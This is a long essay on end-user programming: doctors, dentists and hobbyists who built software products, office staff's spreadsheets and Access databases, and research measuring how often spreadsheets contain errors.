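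Randall Oates, a family doctor in Arkansas, gave up coding much sooner. One evening in the flu season of 1987, he sat down with about 70 charts and kept writing the same sentences. He started by copying and pasting notes in a word processor, then spent parts of two years experimenting with HyperCard. By 1989 he was doing all his charts and prescriptions on the computer. He showed the system at a family doctors' meeting in 1990, and 30 doctors were using it by the end of that year. So many of them called with questions that he stopped handing it out.

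In 1992 Oates hired Greg Lose, an Apple sales representative who admired the program, and told him to try to turn it into a commercial product. Oates told HCPLive that he had not written a line of code since. By the time of that interview, the product, SOAPware, had between 30,000 and 40,000 users. Oates's prototype shows that a doctor with HyperCard could build something thirty colleagues wanted, but not that he could have supported a thousand times as many users.

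Jordan Sparks, a dentist, ran into the same difficulty with Open Dental, a program for managing dental practices. According to the company's history (Open Dental, 2022), he ran the business from the back of his surgery for the first few years, and his staff answered support calls between patients. He eventually closed the practice and hired engineers and a chief executive, and the company grew to more than 300 employees. The history credits Sparks with the original design and development but doesn't mention his training or the language he used, so it is better evidence about the work of supporting users than about untrained programming.

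Doctors could also turn their ideas into products without writing code. Andrew Ury, another physician HCPLive profiled, meant to sell a record system from the start and had programmers working in his basement by 1984. Thousands of practices were using the system by 2006. Ury's company and Bertman's both drew on a doctor's knowledge of what happens during an appointment, but only Bertman's depended on the doctor's skill with Visual Basic.

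Commercial successes built with Access are harder to find. In the web forum thread *10 Successful Access Commerical Programs*, a developer named Sorrells asked for examples to convince a doubtful client that a commercial Access program was possible. The examples included software for tracking assets and for complying with environmental rules, but many of the products required the customer to own Access already. Sorrells guessed that perhaps one per cent of Access programs were on general sale, but had no statistics. Sorrells was also having great trouble making an Access application that would install on any PC, an obstacle that disappears inside a company where everybody has the same software.

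*The Mini Electronic Medical Record* describes a record system that some doctors built in Access and kept for their own practice. It gave them many of the advantages of a commercial system at a much lower price. They found it easy to maintain and change, and they expected to replace it once the commercial products had improved. The program did much the same job as Bertman's first version, but it would not count as a successful product because the doctors never tried to make it one.

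### Free downloads that became jobs

Nick Bradbury, the developer who had struggled with Visual Basic's runtime files, wrote HomeSite, a web page editor, in Delphi. He was a cartoonist when he had the idea, but he had been programming since his father brought home a computer when he was 15. He learned BASIC and then assembly language, which is very close to the processor's own instructions. Magazines published several of his games, and at 18 he sold two more through a company he formed with his father. He failed out of a computer science degree at the University of Missouri-Rolla, then switched to journalism at another university and drew a comic strip for the student newspaper.

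In 1993, after the local newspaper that employed him as a cartoonist closed, Bradbury took a temporary office job and stayed on most evenings to teach himself to use a PC. He explains in *Born to Code, Part II* that he began to publish his old strips on the web, disliked every program he tried for editing the pages, and decided to write one. His first attempt was slow and ugly, but he soon felt sure enough of his skills to leave for a full-time programming job. He was already a professional programmer when he rewrote the editor in Delphi.

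One night he put the new version on his comic strip site and told a couple of software download sites about it. By morning more than a thousand people had downloaded it. Soon he was getting a couple of hundred e-mails a day about a program he had written for himself. He released a paid version, which he thinks sold about 200 copies on its first day, and left his job. To cope with the questions, he replaced e-mail support with a web forum, where customers also voted on which features he should add next.

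The forum improved the program but didn't reduce the work enough. Bradbury could hire people or sell the business, and he chose to sell so he could keep writing code. Microsoft and Allaire, a young internet company, both made offers. Allaire would let him work from home, which mattered because his wife's father was very ill. He sold HomeSite to Allaire in 1997 and worked there for 18 months. His code was evidently good enough for two software companies to want it, but he couldn't answer all the customers alone.

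Adam Ryland's route was slower. As a student in Britain, he wrote a game about running a professional wrestling company, partly to practise programming, and submitted it as a project for an A-level, an exam British students usually take at 18. According to PC Gamer's *For over 20 years, these obscure wrestling sims have been taking players*, he put it online for a few friends, then updated the free game more or less alone until 2003 while working a day job. Giant Bomb's *Total Extreme Wrestling 2004* says he wrote the 1995 version in QBasic and Turbo Pascal and the 2002 version in Visual Basic. A games publisher noticed that people on its forums kept discussing the game, and offered him full-time work a few weeks after his employer went bust. The first paid version came out in March 2004.

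Ryland had done an A-level project in the subject, which arguably counts as schooling, and had eight years of practice before anyone paid for the game. If an early version miscalculated a wrestler's popularity, no one lost money.

### Myst

Myst, a 1993 adventure game in which the player explores deserted islands and works out how to operate the machines on them, is by far the biggest seller in this group. Five people made it as a HyperCard stack, using ordinary Macintosh software. Rand Miller, the older of the two brothers behind it, was a programmer at a bank in Texas when HyperCard came out, although the game's ordinary tools make it a favourite example of what non-programmers could do.

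His brother Robyn was a student who had never owned a computer. According to The Digital Antiquarian's *The Manhole*, which quotes both brothers at length, Rand wanted to make an electronic storybook for children and sent Robyn HyperCard so that he could draw the pictures. Robyn drew a manhole whose cover slid away when clicked, and then, because he didn't want to turn the page, he drew what lay below. He kept sending drawings of new places, and Rand connected them and made them respond to clicks. In 1988 they advertised the result, The Manhole, in a small notice at the back of a magazine and rented a tiny booth at a HyperCard trade show, where they met its future publisher.

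Robyn's inexperience probably helped. Other adventure games surrounded the picture with command buttons, but The Manhole had none, perhaps because he didn't know they were customary. However, when the publisher wanted to sell the game for MS-DOS computers, which had no equivalent of HyperCard, its staff had to write an engine to run it.

The publisher later went bankrupt and stopped paying royalties. A Japanese company, Sunsoft, then offered the brothers $265,000 to make a game for adults, which became Myst. Rand and another programmer, Rich Watson, did the work in HyperCard. Robyn and Chuck Carter made the images, and Chris Brandkamp recorded the sounds. HyperCard made it hard to let players pick up objects and use them elsewhere, so the team designed puzzles around fixed levers and wheels instead. They also tested the design more thoroughly than most amateurs do. Before they had a game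 to show, they described the scenario to outsiders and listened to what those people tried to do. Later they spent hours sitting behind players and watching.

The Digital Antiquarian puts Myst's sales at more than six million boxed copies for computers by the end of the decade. The Strong National Museum of Play gives about six million for all versions, including those for consoles and phones. The figures differ slightly and neither comes from the publisher's accounts, but Myst was certainly the best-selling PC game until The Sims overtook it. Its success is strong evidence that HyperCard could support a major commercial product. It is weaker evidence of what untrained people can build alone, because a professional did the programming from the first day, while his untrained brother contributed the art and much of the design.

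### Two plugin businesses

WordPress gave small developers a large market because any site owner could install a plugin in a few minutes. Cory Miller, a former newspaper journalist according to WordCamp Raleigh's *Cory Miller*, founded iThemes with partners in January 2008. He explains on the podcast Streamlined Solopreneur that the company sold themes, which control how a site looks, for its first year and then moved into plugins. Its best-known plugin, BackupBuddy, copies a whole site so that the owner can restore or move it. According to WordCamp Canada's *Cory Miller* (2024), the firm grew from a home office into a business worth millions of dollars, with more than 25 people, before a web hosting company acquired it in 2018.

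Miller clearly came from a career outside programming, but it is unclear how much of the code he wrote, since these accounts describe him as an entrepreneur. The company also bought at least one product from a developer. Post Status, a news site about the WordPress business, reported that iThemes hired Chris Wiegman and acquired his security plugin, which people had already downloaded more than a million times.

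Pippin Williamson may have been self-taught, but he was already working in the trade when he began to sell plugins, so he wasn't a non-professional in the sense used here. According to the podcast Product People, he started out building websites for whoever would pay him. He told Indie Hackers that he sold his plugins through another company's marketplace until early 2012. He wanted to sell them from his own site but disliked the available tools, so he wrote Easy Digital Downloads, a plugin for selling files. Two more core developers joined during 2013 (Williamson, 2014, *2013 in Review*). Post Status' *Easy Digital Downloads approaching $500,000 annual revenue* gives the plugin's revenue in its headline and guesses that close to half of the money went on contractors, payouts and fees. Product People puts the revenue of his plugin business as a whole at more than $1 million a year.

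### How untrained were they?

The table leaves out Open Dental and iThemes, because it isn't clear what training Sparks had or how much Miller programmed.

| Product | The author's programming before the first version | Who wrote the version that sold widely |
|---|---|---|
| RealData | none reported | Gallinelli and his company |
| Amazing Charts | none reported | Bertman, later with staff |
| SOAPware | none reported | Lose and later staff |
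| YNAB | none reported | Brown, working with Mecham |
| Business Plan Pro | ten years of spreadsheet macros | hired programmers, with a third by Berry |
| Total Extreme Wrestling | practice and a school project | Ryland |
| HomeSite | published games and part of a computing degree | Bradbury, by then a professional |
| Easy Digital Downloads | paid work on websites and earlier plugins | Williamson, later with other developers |
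| Myst | Rand a bank's programmer, Robyn none | Rand Miller and Watson |

Founders listed as "none reported" may still have had some programming experience. Founders like to tell stories in which they stumble into success, and Amazing Charts uses its founder's profession in its advertising, so they may not mention it. With that caveat, only Gallinelli and Bertman appear both to have started with no programming experience and to have sold their own work widely. Gallinelli's program followed the steps of a property analysis and Bertman's followed those of a patient appointment, both established professional routines.

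The tool used to build a product is a poor guide to whether its developer was a professional programmer. A family doctor and a bank's programmer both used HyperCard. Bertman learned Visual Basic from scratch, and professionals used it to write most of Business Plan Pro. A list of famous Delphi programs would likewise need a biography of each developer to show their training.

Nearly all of the developers had the same problem as their users. Myst is the exception, because Sunsoft chose the kind of product and the Millers had seen almost none of the adventure games on the market. Cheap distribution also helped. The difference is clearest between Berry, whose boxes came back from the shops, and Bradbury, who reached a thousand people overnight at almost no cost. But low-cost distribution can't have been essential, because RealData sold software for 14 years before it had a website.

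Most of the people who built these products eventually needed help from others, but for different reasons. Mecham and Berry wanted a kind of program they couldn't build alone. Bradbury, Oates and Sparks had programs that people liked, but they couldn't keep up with users' questions, and better programming skills would not have solved that problem.

### The failures nobody recorded

All of these stories come from people whose products succeeded, and this survivorship bias affects the explanation of success as well as its apparent frequency. Knowing the users' problem is surely common among people who build software for their own work. If so, most of those who failed knew the problem too, and that knowledge can't explain why Mecham and Bertman did better.

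Comparing two products by the same author is more informative. Berry knew as much about business plans in 1993 as in 1996, yet his templates nearly ruined him and his standalone program made him successful. The most obvious change was the rewrite, which he believes made the difference, but the market changed too. Berry says the internet became useful in 1995, and that year the company also opened a website full of sample plans. Bradbury eventually wrote a hit, but the two games he wrote as a teenager earned a few hundred dollars despite good reviews. Both men's failures are on record only because they later had a success to write about.

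Post Status' report on iThemes describes a smaller disappointment. Several people were working full-time or nearly so on a product called Exchange, but it had not yet reached what Miller called "critical mass". An established company could keep supporting it for a while. A lone accountant whose spreadsheet sold three copies would have let the website lapse, and the press would not have reported it.

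So no one can calculate a success rate. The nine products in the table could have come from 90 attempts, a rate of one in ten, or from 900,000, a rate of one in a hundred thousand, and the founders' stories would be the same either way.

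## What did people build for use inside their own organisations?

Staff used spreadsheets for very simple tasks, such as storing lists and working out their expenses, according to earlier surveys summarised in *Considering Functional Spreadsheet Operator Usage Suggests the Value of Example Driven Modelling* (2008). The surveys also found that managers in some organisations used them to decide how to run an entire department.

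Other software did more specialised jobs. An employee of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, wrote in an email that a shared directory held "traders models, position managers, one off spreadsheets and custom databases". *An Algorithm for Building an Electronic Database* describes a surgical team that built its case records in Access. Each surgeon filled in a printed form straight after an operation, and a doctor or nurse practitioner then entered the details. Drop-down menus kept the wording consistent enough to search. The finance department of a wholesale food company had a workbook with 356 sheets, one for each week from late 2003 to 2011.

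This kind of software was common in some departments and absent from others. *Defining and Adopting an EUC Policy* (Turner, 2019) describes how Wesleyan, a British insurer with about 1,500 staff, tried to find every application that its IT department did not support. At least nine in ten were spreadsheets, and the rest included Access databases and reporting programs. The applications were concentrated in certain areas of the business, and 46 managers replied that their departments had none to assess.

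### Why staff built it themselves

One reason people built their own software was the long wait for the IT department. Turner recalls that a department's needs sometimes changed before its new system was ready. Spreadsheets let people avoid the wait, but the queue for professional help remained. In eWeek's *The Battle Wages On Over Unapproved Apps*, a columnist who had built several unauthorised projects suggested that IT managers who investigated one would probably find that their own staff had earlier refused to help.

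Some firms had hardly any IT staff left to ask. On SQLServerCentral (2010), a forum for database specialists, an employee of a small manufacturer wrote that its IT department had shrunk from seven people to one after the firm moved to its parent company's SAP system, a large software package for running a business. The employee added that getting data out of SAP was so hard that the firm "lives and breathes on Access and Excel systems".

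Finance departments also had gaps between their official systems. For *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments*, McDaid, MacRuairi and colleagues (2011) scanned the shared files of two departments, one at the food company and one at a government body. They found large workbooks in which staff had matched data from the accounting system and other applications against standard lists. Even if the accounting system worked as designed, someone would still have had to combine its figures with everything else before the monthly report.

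Staff also knew things that a programmer would have had to ask about. Another developer on the forum had worked with one company for about 12 years and still said the biggest daily problem was not knowing enough about its business. This developer often learned more from looking over a one-sheet workbook than from any meeting about what users wanted. Laura, an accountant whom Nardi and Miller interviewed, knew that sales always fell and expenses always rose in the month of her industry's biggest trade show. She could see at once that an odd-looking budget was right, whereas a programmer might have tried to correct it.

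### The colleague who knew the tool better

Nardi and Miller had planned to interview spreadsheet users one at a time, but spouses, relatives and co-workers kept joining in because the spreadsheets were partly theirs. Some people couldn't remember who had written which part.

Betty was the chief financial officer of a start-up with eight employees, and her husband Buzz was a professional programmer there. Betty built the basic spreadsheets herself, including the layout, and Buzz helped with graphs and difficult formulas. In a conventional project, she would have described what she needed and he would have written it. Here, he could see from her half-finished sheet what she was trying to do and where she needed his help, so she didn't have to write a specification.

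Office workers often got help from what Nardi and Miller called a local developer, someone who knew a few applications well, was willing to read the manuals, and informally advised colleagues. One was Ray, who managed a finance department in a large corporation. He made budget templates for his staff of seven, who filled in the figures for their own areas and built on the templates as needed. He had taken an advanced course that covered macros but preferred to spend his time on forecasting, so he asked a programmer in customer support to write the menus. Laura's manager also made templates for her and her staff. She drafted the annual budget, and he adjusted the estimates and added a page comparing them with the current year's.

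This arrangement let many people benefit from a small amount of expertise. A club treasurer has to discover the dollar sign in a formula without help, but a clerk in Ray's department could use a sheet where Ray had already put it in the right place. However, people also relied on formulas they could not have written, and a department could be in trouble if its expert left.

Nardi and Miller based the paper on interviews with six users and three industry specialists, plus notes on two more users. With so few people, several of them skilled programmers, the study can't show how common such cooperation was, but later evidence points the same way. Managers told McDaid and colleagues that a few advanced users wrote the lookup formulas in workbooks that others then shared. Gordon, of Microsoft Research, and co-authors interviewed seven people about how they learned new spreadsheet features and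 found the process was informal, opportunistic and social.

### What was in Enron's workbooks

Companies rarely let researchers see their spreadsheets, which may contain pricing models or embarrassing mistakes. Enron's became available because the legal investigation into the company made its emails public. In *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014) extracted the Excel attachments from the mail of 130 employees. After removing duplicates, they had 16,189 workbooks and could analyse 15,770 of them.

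Only 9,120 of these, or 58 per cent, contained formulas. The others were lists and tables that someone had typed or pasted in, so they were not programs in Ko and colleagues' sense.

The table combines averages from Hermans and Murphy-Hill with medians and maximums from Jansen's *Enron versus EUSES* (2015). The two sets don't match exactly because Jansen ignored empty worksheets and seems to have left out workbooks without formulas.

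| In each Enron workbook | Average | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | 6,191 | 701 | 889,952 |
| Worksheets | 5.1 | 1 | 175 |
| Formulas, where there are any | 2,223 | 128 | 175,568 |
| Different formulas, counting copies once | 100 | 14 | 6,862 |

A typical workbook was therefore quite small, and a few enormous ones pulled up the averages. Someone could read 14 different formulas in a few minutes, but not 6,862. The formulas were mostly simple. About three-quarters of the workbooks with functions used only functions from the same set of 15, which included the four arithmetic operators, and only 47 workbooks used custom functions written in VBA.

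Excel was nonetheless central to the company's work. An advertisement for a trader's job listed advanced spreadsheet skills as essential and trading experience as "a plus". Over about 15 months, 44,214 emails had a workbook attached, roughly 100 a day and 6.2 per cent of all messages. People used these emails to send out updates and sometimes to explain the calculations. One message set out how the attached sheet would value the next year's pollution allowances, so a colleague who kept only the workbook would have lost the instructions.

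The daily figure may be a little high, since a message between two of the 130 employees could appear in both mailboxes. But the collection leaves out workbooks that nobody emailed. An energy trading company also probably needed more models than most businesses.

The two finance departments are useful to compare because McDaid and colleagues scanned their whole shared drives. The government body had 12,378 workbooks for about 10 finance staff, and the food company had 57,446 for up to 20. Staff made many of these files by copying the previous month's, week's or day's workbook and replacing the figures, so one monthly report could produce 12 files a year. Each of the food company's eight heaviest users had been the last person to save more than 400 files in 15 months.

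About a quarter of the government body's workbooks and a sixth of the food company's also drew data from another workbook. One file at the food company, a daily bank report, supplied data to more than 250 others. Users had in effect built a large information system that no one had planned, and managers were concerned when they saw diagrams of some of the links.

### How long a workbook lived and how many people used it

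The figures researchers most often repeat come from Robeco, a Dutch asset management company. For *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams*, Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2010) interviewed 27 of its analysts, who used Excel for an average of three hours a day. On average, each of their spreadsheets lasted more than five years and had 13 analysts using it. About half of the tasks they described were calculations that led directly to a decision, such as finding the lowest-earning stocks to remove from a portfolio.

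In *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (2019), by contrast, only 16 per cent of the university staff who answered said that the spreadsheets they created typically lasted more than two years. The university's finance and registry units had more than 39,000 spreadsheets on the network. Most of these were probably redundant, and the same may be true of the finance departments' 65,000.

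Long-lived workbooks came disproportionately from experienced users like Ray, which helps to reconcile these results. *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (2008) surveyed users and compared them by experience. In the more experienced group, 70 per cent said that their models lasted more than a year on average, and 47 per cent said that their spreadsheets often became "permanent assets" of the organisation, compared with 2 per cent of the less experienced group.

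Thirteen users also looks high for an ordinary workbook. Half of the survey's respondents made spreadsheets for between two and five other people, and only 18 per cent made them for more than five. The Robeco analysts may have had their most important spreadsheets in mind, and one file that the whole company opens can raise an average a lot. Five years and 13 users reasonably describes a workbook that a department relies on, but most workbooks never reached that stage.

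### From a clerk's workbook to a departmental database

*Journey to Access*, a post on an Access developer's blog, No Longer Set, uses an invented example to show how a departmental database begins. A local government clerk takes over building permits and inherits the previous clerk's notebook of instructions and a large Excel file with a row for each request. The clerk types in the caller's details, assigns the next permit number, prints a Word form and writes the number on it by hand. If another office refuses the permit, the clerk copies a standard letter, retypes the applicant's address and the reason, and records the posting date in Excel. The instructions for the quarterly report fill five pages, and producing it takes three hours of copying and pasting.

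The clerk, who is not a programmer, restricts the reasons for refusal to a fixed list and sets Excel to highlight forms that never came back. The clerk then records a macro of the whole quarterly routine, which runs in under a second. The post ends with a hint that next quarter will go less well. A recorded macro normally repeats the same steps on the same cells, so it may miss some requests if the new quarter has more than the last.

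Suppose the clerk now moves the records into linked tables in Access, which can assign each permit number, put the right address on the letter and count the refusals for any quarter. The approving office soon asks for a copy of the form so that it can enter its own decisions. A colleague at the front desk starts using the database to answer callers' questions. After a year the office can't issue a permit without the database, although no one commissioned a permit system.

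Real databases grew in much the same way. The eWeek columnist had a friend whose department ran a project on a database the company had not approved. It gained so many users and became so important that it could no longer be kept hidden. An IT worker wrote on SQLServerCentral (2013) of having lost count of the Access databases brought in for rebuilding. Departments had built them with the automatic form tools and sought help only once they slowed down or malfunctioned.

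*Documentation system for plant transformation service and research* (Köhl and Gremmels, 2010) gives a much fuller account of a departmental database, at a plant research institute in Germany. One of the institute's service units produced genetically modified plants for other researchers, using methods with many steps and growth media that could contain 20 or more ingredients. Staff kept the methods in text files, the results in lab books and the schedule in diaries, and passed on some details only by word of mouth. An Access database replaced all this. It linked each experiment to a method and each step of the method to its media. It used the starting date to work out when every step was due, and printed a schedule for the next nine or 31 days.

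Köhl and Gremmels designed the database around how the laboratory worked. It printed labels that could survive sterilisation, because the computer was seldom near the bench. Staff could copy an old method and change the copy, keeping the original for anyone checking a past experiment. At first the database wasn't connected to the institute's central system, so staff had to enter some information in both. The unit later connected the two. Köhl and Gremmels don't say whether they had any training in programming, so the database is better evidence of what a department could do with Access than of what a beginner could do.

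### What it saved

Köhl and Gremmels report that their database made the unit more efficient over several years of use, and that staff could hand work over more easily when someone was away. Commercial laboratory systems cost more than most academic institutions could afford. A paramedic programme also chose Access for a low-cost database of its patients' risk factors and follow-up visits, but *Development and evaluation of a low-cost database solution* reports that paramedics came and went so often that the team had to keep training new ones.

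Measurements of time saved are rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Hospital Scheduling* describes a hospital department that produced its staff rota in Excel, using macros made with ChatGPT's help. The first rota took about two hours instead of four, and the department thought that applying the same explicit rules to everyone reduced arguments. The time saving is an estimate from very limited use, and the macros still needed work.

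Savings of this size can take years to make up for the time spent building something. The permit clerk's macro would save 12 hours a year if it worked every quarter. A clerk who spent two 40-hour weeks building a database only to produce that report would need almost seven years to get the time back, though the database would also save a few minutes on every letter. Some organisations doubted that they were gaining much at all. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (2008), written by bank staff, called their colleagues' use of these tools "depressingly inefficient", and McDaid and colleagues thought automation might do the finance departments' daily copying better.

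But there was often no well-designed official system, and the alternative was the notebook and the five pages of instructions. Even when a professional replacement arrived, users didn't always prefer it. A developer on the 2010 forum had built an Access database for a manufacturing group, with about 20 people using it at once. The company replaced it after about two years with a system built on more advanced Microsoft tools, and the group's manager later said he wished he could still use the old one.

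## How often was the software wrong?

Spreadsheets are the only end-user software whose errors researchers have measured for decades. The figures may not apply to Access databases, Visual Basic programs or WordPress plugins, because users make different mistakes in each tool and each tool catches different ones. For example, the blank "paid" box that hides a debtor from the Access query is harmless in Excel, which treats it as zero and calculates the debt correctly.

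### Errors in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, people build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer, so researchers can find every mistake. In one task, participants turn a paragraph of prices, salaries, rent and expected sales into two years of income statements for a company that sells microwave slow cookers to restaurants. The usual measure is the cell error rate, the share of cells that contain a mistake. It normally leaves out cells that are wrong only because they use a figure from another wrong cell.

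Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii's business school, has collected these studies for many years. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) covers 14 of them, in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks. The average cell error rate was 3.9 per cent. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) gives results for whole spreadsheets. Of 1,170 that people built in experiments, 51 per cent contained at least one error, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

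Experienced people still made many errors. In one experiment, business students who had spent at least 250 hours developing spreadsheets at work got 24 per cent of their spreadsheets wrong, compared with 35 per cent for undergraduates. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

Panko sorts the errors into mechanical slips (such as pointing to the wrong cell), logic errors (where the formula is wrong) and omissions. In one experiment, 45 per cent were logic errors, 31 per cent omissions and 23 per cent mechanical slips. In another, participants had to price a wall built by crews of two working three eight-hour days, and omissions made up more than half of the errors. Most of the people who left something out forgot to multiply by the crew size, the number of days or the number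 of hours, and Excel can't warn anyone about a missing factor.

### From one cell to a whole spreadsheet

A rate of 3.9 per cent sounds low, but it applies to every cell. Suppose that each cell has a probability e of containing a mistake, so the probability that it is right is 1 − e. If mistakes are independent, meaning that an error in one cell makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all n cells are right is 1 − e multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one mistake is whatever remains:

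```
1 − (1 − e)^n
```

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that 100 cells are all correct is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent. The table applies this calculation to other cases, starting with 14 formulas because the median Enron workbook had 14 different ones.

| Cell error rate | 14 formulas | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
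|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 13% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 43% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Real mistakes are not independent. When the club's treasurer leaves out the dollar signs in the first formula and copies it down the column, 39 cells go wrong together. If 100 cells contain only ten different formulas, each copied correctly into ten cells, there are ten chances to make a mistake instead of 100. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the probability of at least one mistake is then about 10 per cent instead of 63, so the number of different formulas is a better choice for n than the number of cells. Mistakes also cluster in spreadsheets whose authors were tired or in a hurry, so at the same average error rate, more spreadsheets have no errors and the rest have more.

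The formula also doesn't account for whether a mistake matters. Panko applies it to chains of calculations that lead to a single final figure, where an error almost anywhere will make that figure wrong, but many spreadsheets don't have that structure.

### Audits of spreadsheets in use

Field audits, which examine spreadsheets already in use, seem to confirm the arithmetic. Panko lists six sets of audits that took several days per spreadsheet and found errors in 94 per cent of the 85 they covered. The samples were small, with 30, 23, 22, seven, two and one spreadsheets. Commercial auditing firms did most of the work, and companies don't choose spreadsheets for an expensive audit at random. They may send the important ones, which their builders took most care over, or the ones that already look suspicious.

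The result also depends on what the auditors count. British tax inspectors examined 273 spreadsheets from small businesses in 1992 and reported errors in 11 per cent, but they counted only errors large enough to increase the tax due. Panko combined that audit with two other early ones and several later ones in 2000, and the total was 24 per cent of 367 spreadsheets with errors. The audits from 1997 onward found errors in 91 per cent of 54 spreadsheets. Panko preferred the later figure because most of the older methods were unlikely to catch a majority of errors.

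The most thorough criticism is *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, by Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) of Dartmouth College's business school. They point out that several of the audits were unpublished and that most gave little or no information about how they defined an error. The largest sample, 30 models for financing projects, consisted of first versions, which the people who built them later revised six times on average. The auditors had counted "issues" to discuss with the builders, and these might or might not be errors.

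Removing those 30 models from Panko's 85 leaves 55, of which 50 had errors, or about nine in ten. The average cell error rate falls much more. Panko had earlier calculated 5.2 per cent from 43 audited spreadsheets, but the 13 left without the 30 early versions average about 1.3 per cent.

Powell and colleagues also doubted that laboratory results apply to offices. A student builds a small spreadsheet alone in a short time and may never use it again. A team may develop an office spreadsheet over months, and repeated use gives people a chance to notice mistakes. But office spreadsheets are also larger, so there are more places to make mistakes. Powell and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to give a reliable error rate, though they did not think the true rate was negligible.

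Their caution has had little effect on how people use the 94 per cent figure. *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 122 papers and, in its introduction, cited earlier work that found faults in about 94 per cent of spreadsheets in use. A press notice about the review was then headlined *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024). The review had not audited any spreadsheets to get this number, and "critical" is stronger than "faults", the term in its introduction.

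### How many errors changed a result

Powell and colleagues then did their own audits. For *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008), they trained students and recent graduates for about ten hours each and gave them a fixed procedure that combined two software tools with a reading of the formulas. The auditors found errors in 47 of 50 spreadsheets and in 1.79 per cent of the 270,722 formula cells. These came from 483 separate mistakes, each affecting ten cells on average, so errors in different cells were not independent.

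The most common error was a number typed into a formula, which accounted for 182 of the 483. If the treasurer types 30 into each formula instead of referring to the cell that holds the fee, every debt is correct until the committee raises the fee. Many people would call this a bad habit rather than an error. Powell and colleagues put the error rate in these spreadsheets between 0.8 and 1.8 per cent, depending on the definition of an error.

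The true rate may well be higher. The auditors couldn't consult the people who built the spreadsheets, and sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they weren't sure it was wrong. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) also objects that the auditors spent only 3.25 hours on an average spreadsheet and may have missed errors that software can't find. Audits that took about a week per spreadsheet found rates of 1.2, 2.2 and 2.5 per cent, but they covered only three spreadsheets.

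In a second study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008), the researchers could talk to the people who had built the spreadsheets. Five people at each of five organisations volunteered a spreadsheet. Two researchers examined each one independently, discussed every suspicious cell with the person who had built it, corrected the confirmed errors and recorded how much the most important affected figure changed.

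They raised 381 issues, of which 117 were errors. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors. Forty-seven errors had no effect on any result, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the same number as the right one. The other 70 errors, in 11 spreadsheets, did change a result. So 64 per cent of the spreadsheets contained an error, but only 44 per cent contained one that made a figure wrong at the time.

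Of the 66 errors whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 changed the figure by less than 10 per cent, while four changed it by more than 100 per cent. The largest changed a figure in a workbook by over $110 million, but the study did not establish whether anyone lost money because of it.

The errors were also unevenly spread. Two spreadsheets from one organisation contained 66 of the 117, while a small consulting firm had no errors in its five spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues credited the firm's highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) hypothesises that the firm used a proper software engineering process.

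People did not seem to be more careful with more important spreadsheets. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled doctors and nurses at a medical practice, where a mistake would probably have been obvious and easy to fix. Others, at a large financial firm, calculated tax liabilities in the billions and were "astonishingly complex" and error-prone.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 25 spreadsheets, all from volunteers. The researchers had asked for recent spreadsheets that their authors understood well, and people may have avoided offering their worst work. Still, the percentages are better evidence than the 94 per cent figure of how likely an office spreadsheet is to give someone a wrong number, because the spreadsheets' authors confirmed the errors and the researchers measured the effect of each one.

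### Why the authors didn't notice

People underestimate how likely their own spreadsheets are to be wrong. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, gave the slow-cooker task to 80 students who had taken two courses involving spreadsheets. Thirty-five worked alone and the other 45 worked in groups of three. Afterwards each student estimated the probability of having made an error. Those who had worked alone gave an average estimate of 18 per cent, but 86 per cent of their spreadsheets were wrong. Those who had worked in groups gave an average of 13 per cent, but 27 per cent of their spreadsheets were wrong.

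Panko later showed one class these results and asked the students who had worked alone whether they thought they were among the few who had got it right, and well over half raised their hands.

These were students working for extra credit, but experienced people have shown similar confidence. In a 1987 experiment, nine highly experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. All nine made at least one error, 63 per cent of the spreadsheets were wrong, and on average the developers were "quite confident" that their work was accurate. Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they catch and can't know about the ones they miss, so every correction makes them more confident that they can find errors. Skipping checks also saves time, and usually nothing bad happens straight away.

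This gives reason to doubt Nardi and Miller's 1991 finding that spreadsheet users tracked down errors before they could do real harm. Nardi and Miller relied on what users told them and did not audit the spreadsheets.

In a second experiment, Panko told some participants what share of earlier students had got the same task wrong. According to *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), the warning made them less overconfident and made their spreadsheets slightly more accurate.

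Some spreadsheet authors know that a formula is wrong. When Powell and colleagues pointed out errors, several spreadsheet authors replied that the result was close enough, or that nobody used it any more. It can be sensible not to spend time fixing an error in an unused part of a workbook, but the error becomes a problem when a colleague inherits the workbook and starts using that part again.

### Professionals make errors too

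Lack of training probably doesn't explain all of these errors, because professional programmers start with similar error rates. Panko cites four large collections of industrial code inspections, which found errors in 1.9 to 3.7 per cent of lines. The comparison with 3.9 per cent of spreadsheet cells is rough, because a cell and a line of code are different units, but it suggests that a non-professional's first draft is not dramatically worse than a professional's.

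Professionals then spend much more time looking for errors. In 84 software projects at 27 organisations, testing took between 27 and 34 per cent of all development resources. A later report put testing at 40 to 60 per cent of working time for teams at Microsoft. Panko reports that after several rounds of testing, about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of lines still contain an error. This is close to the first row of the table above, so a finished professional program of 1,000 lines probably still has at least one mistake, but far fewer than it started with.

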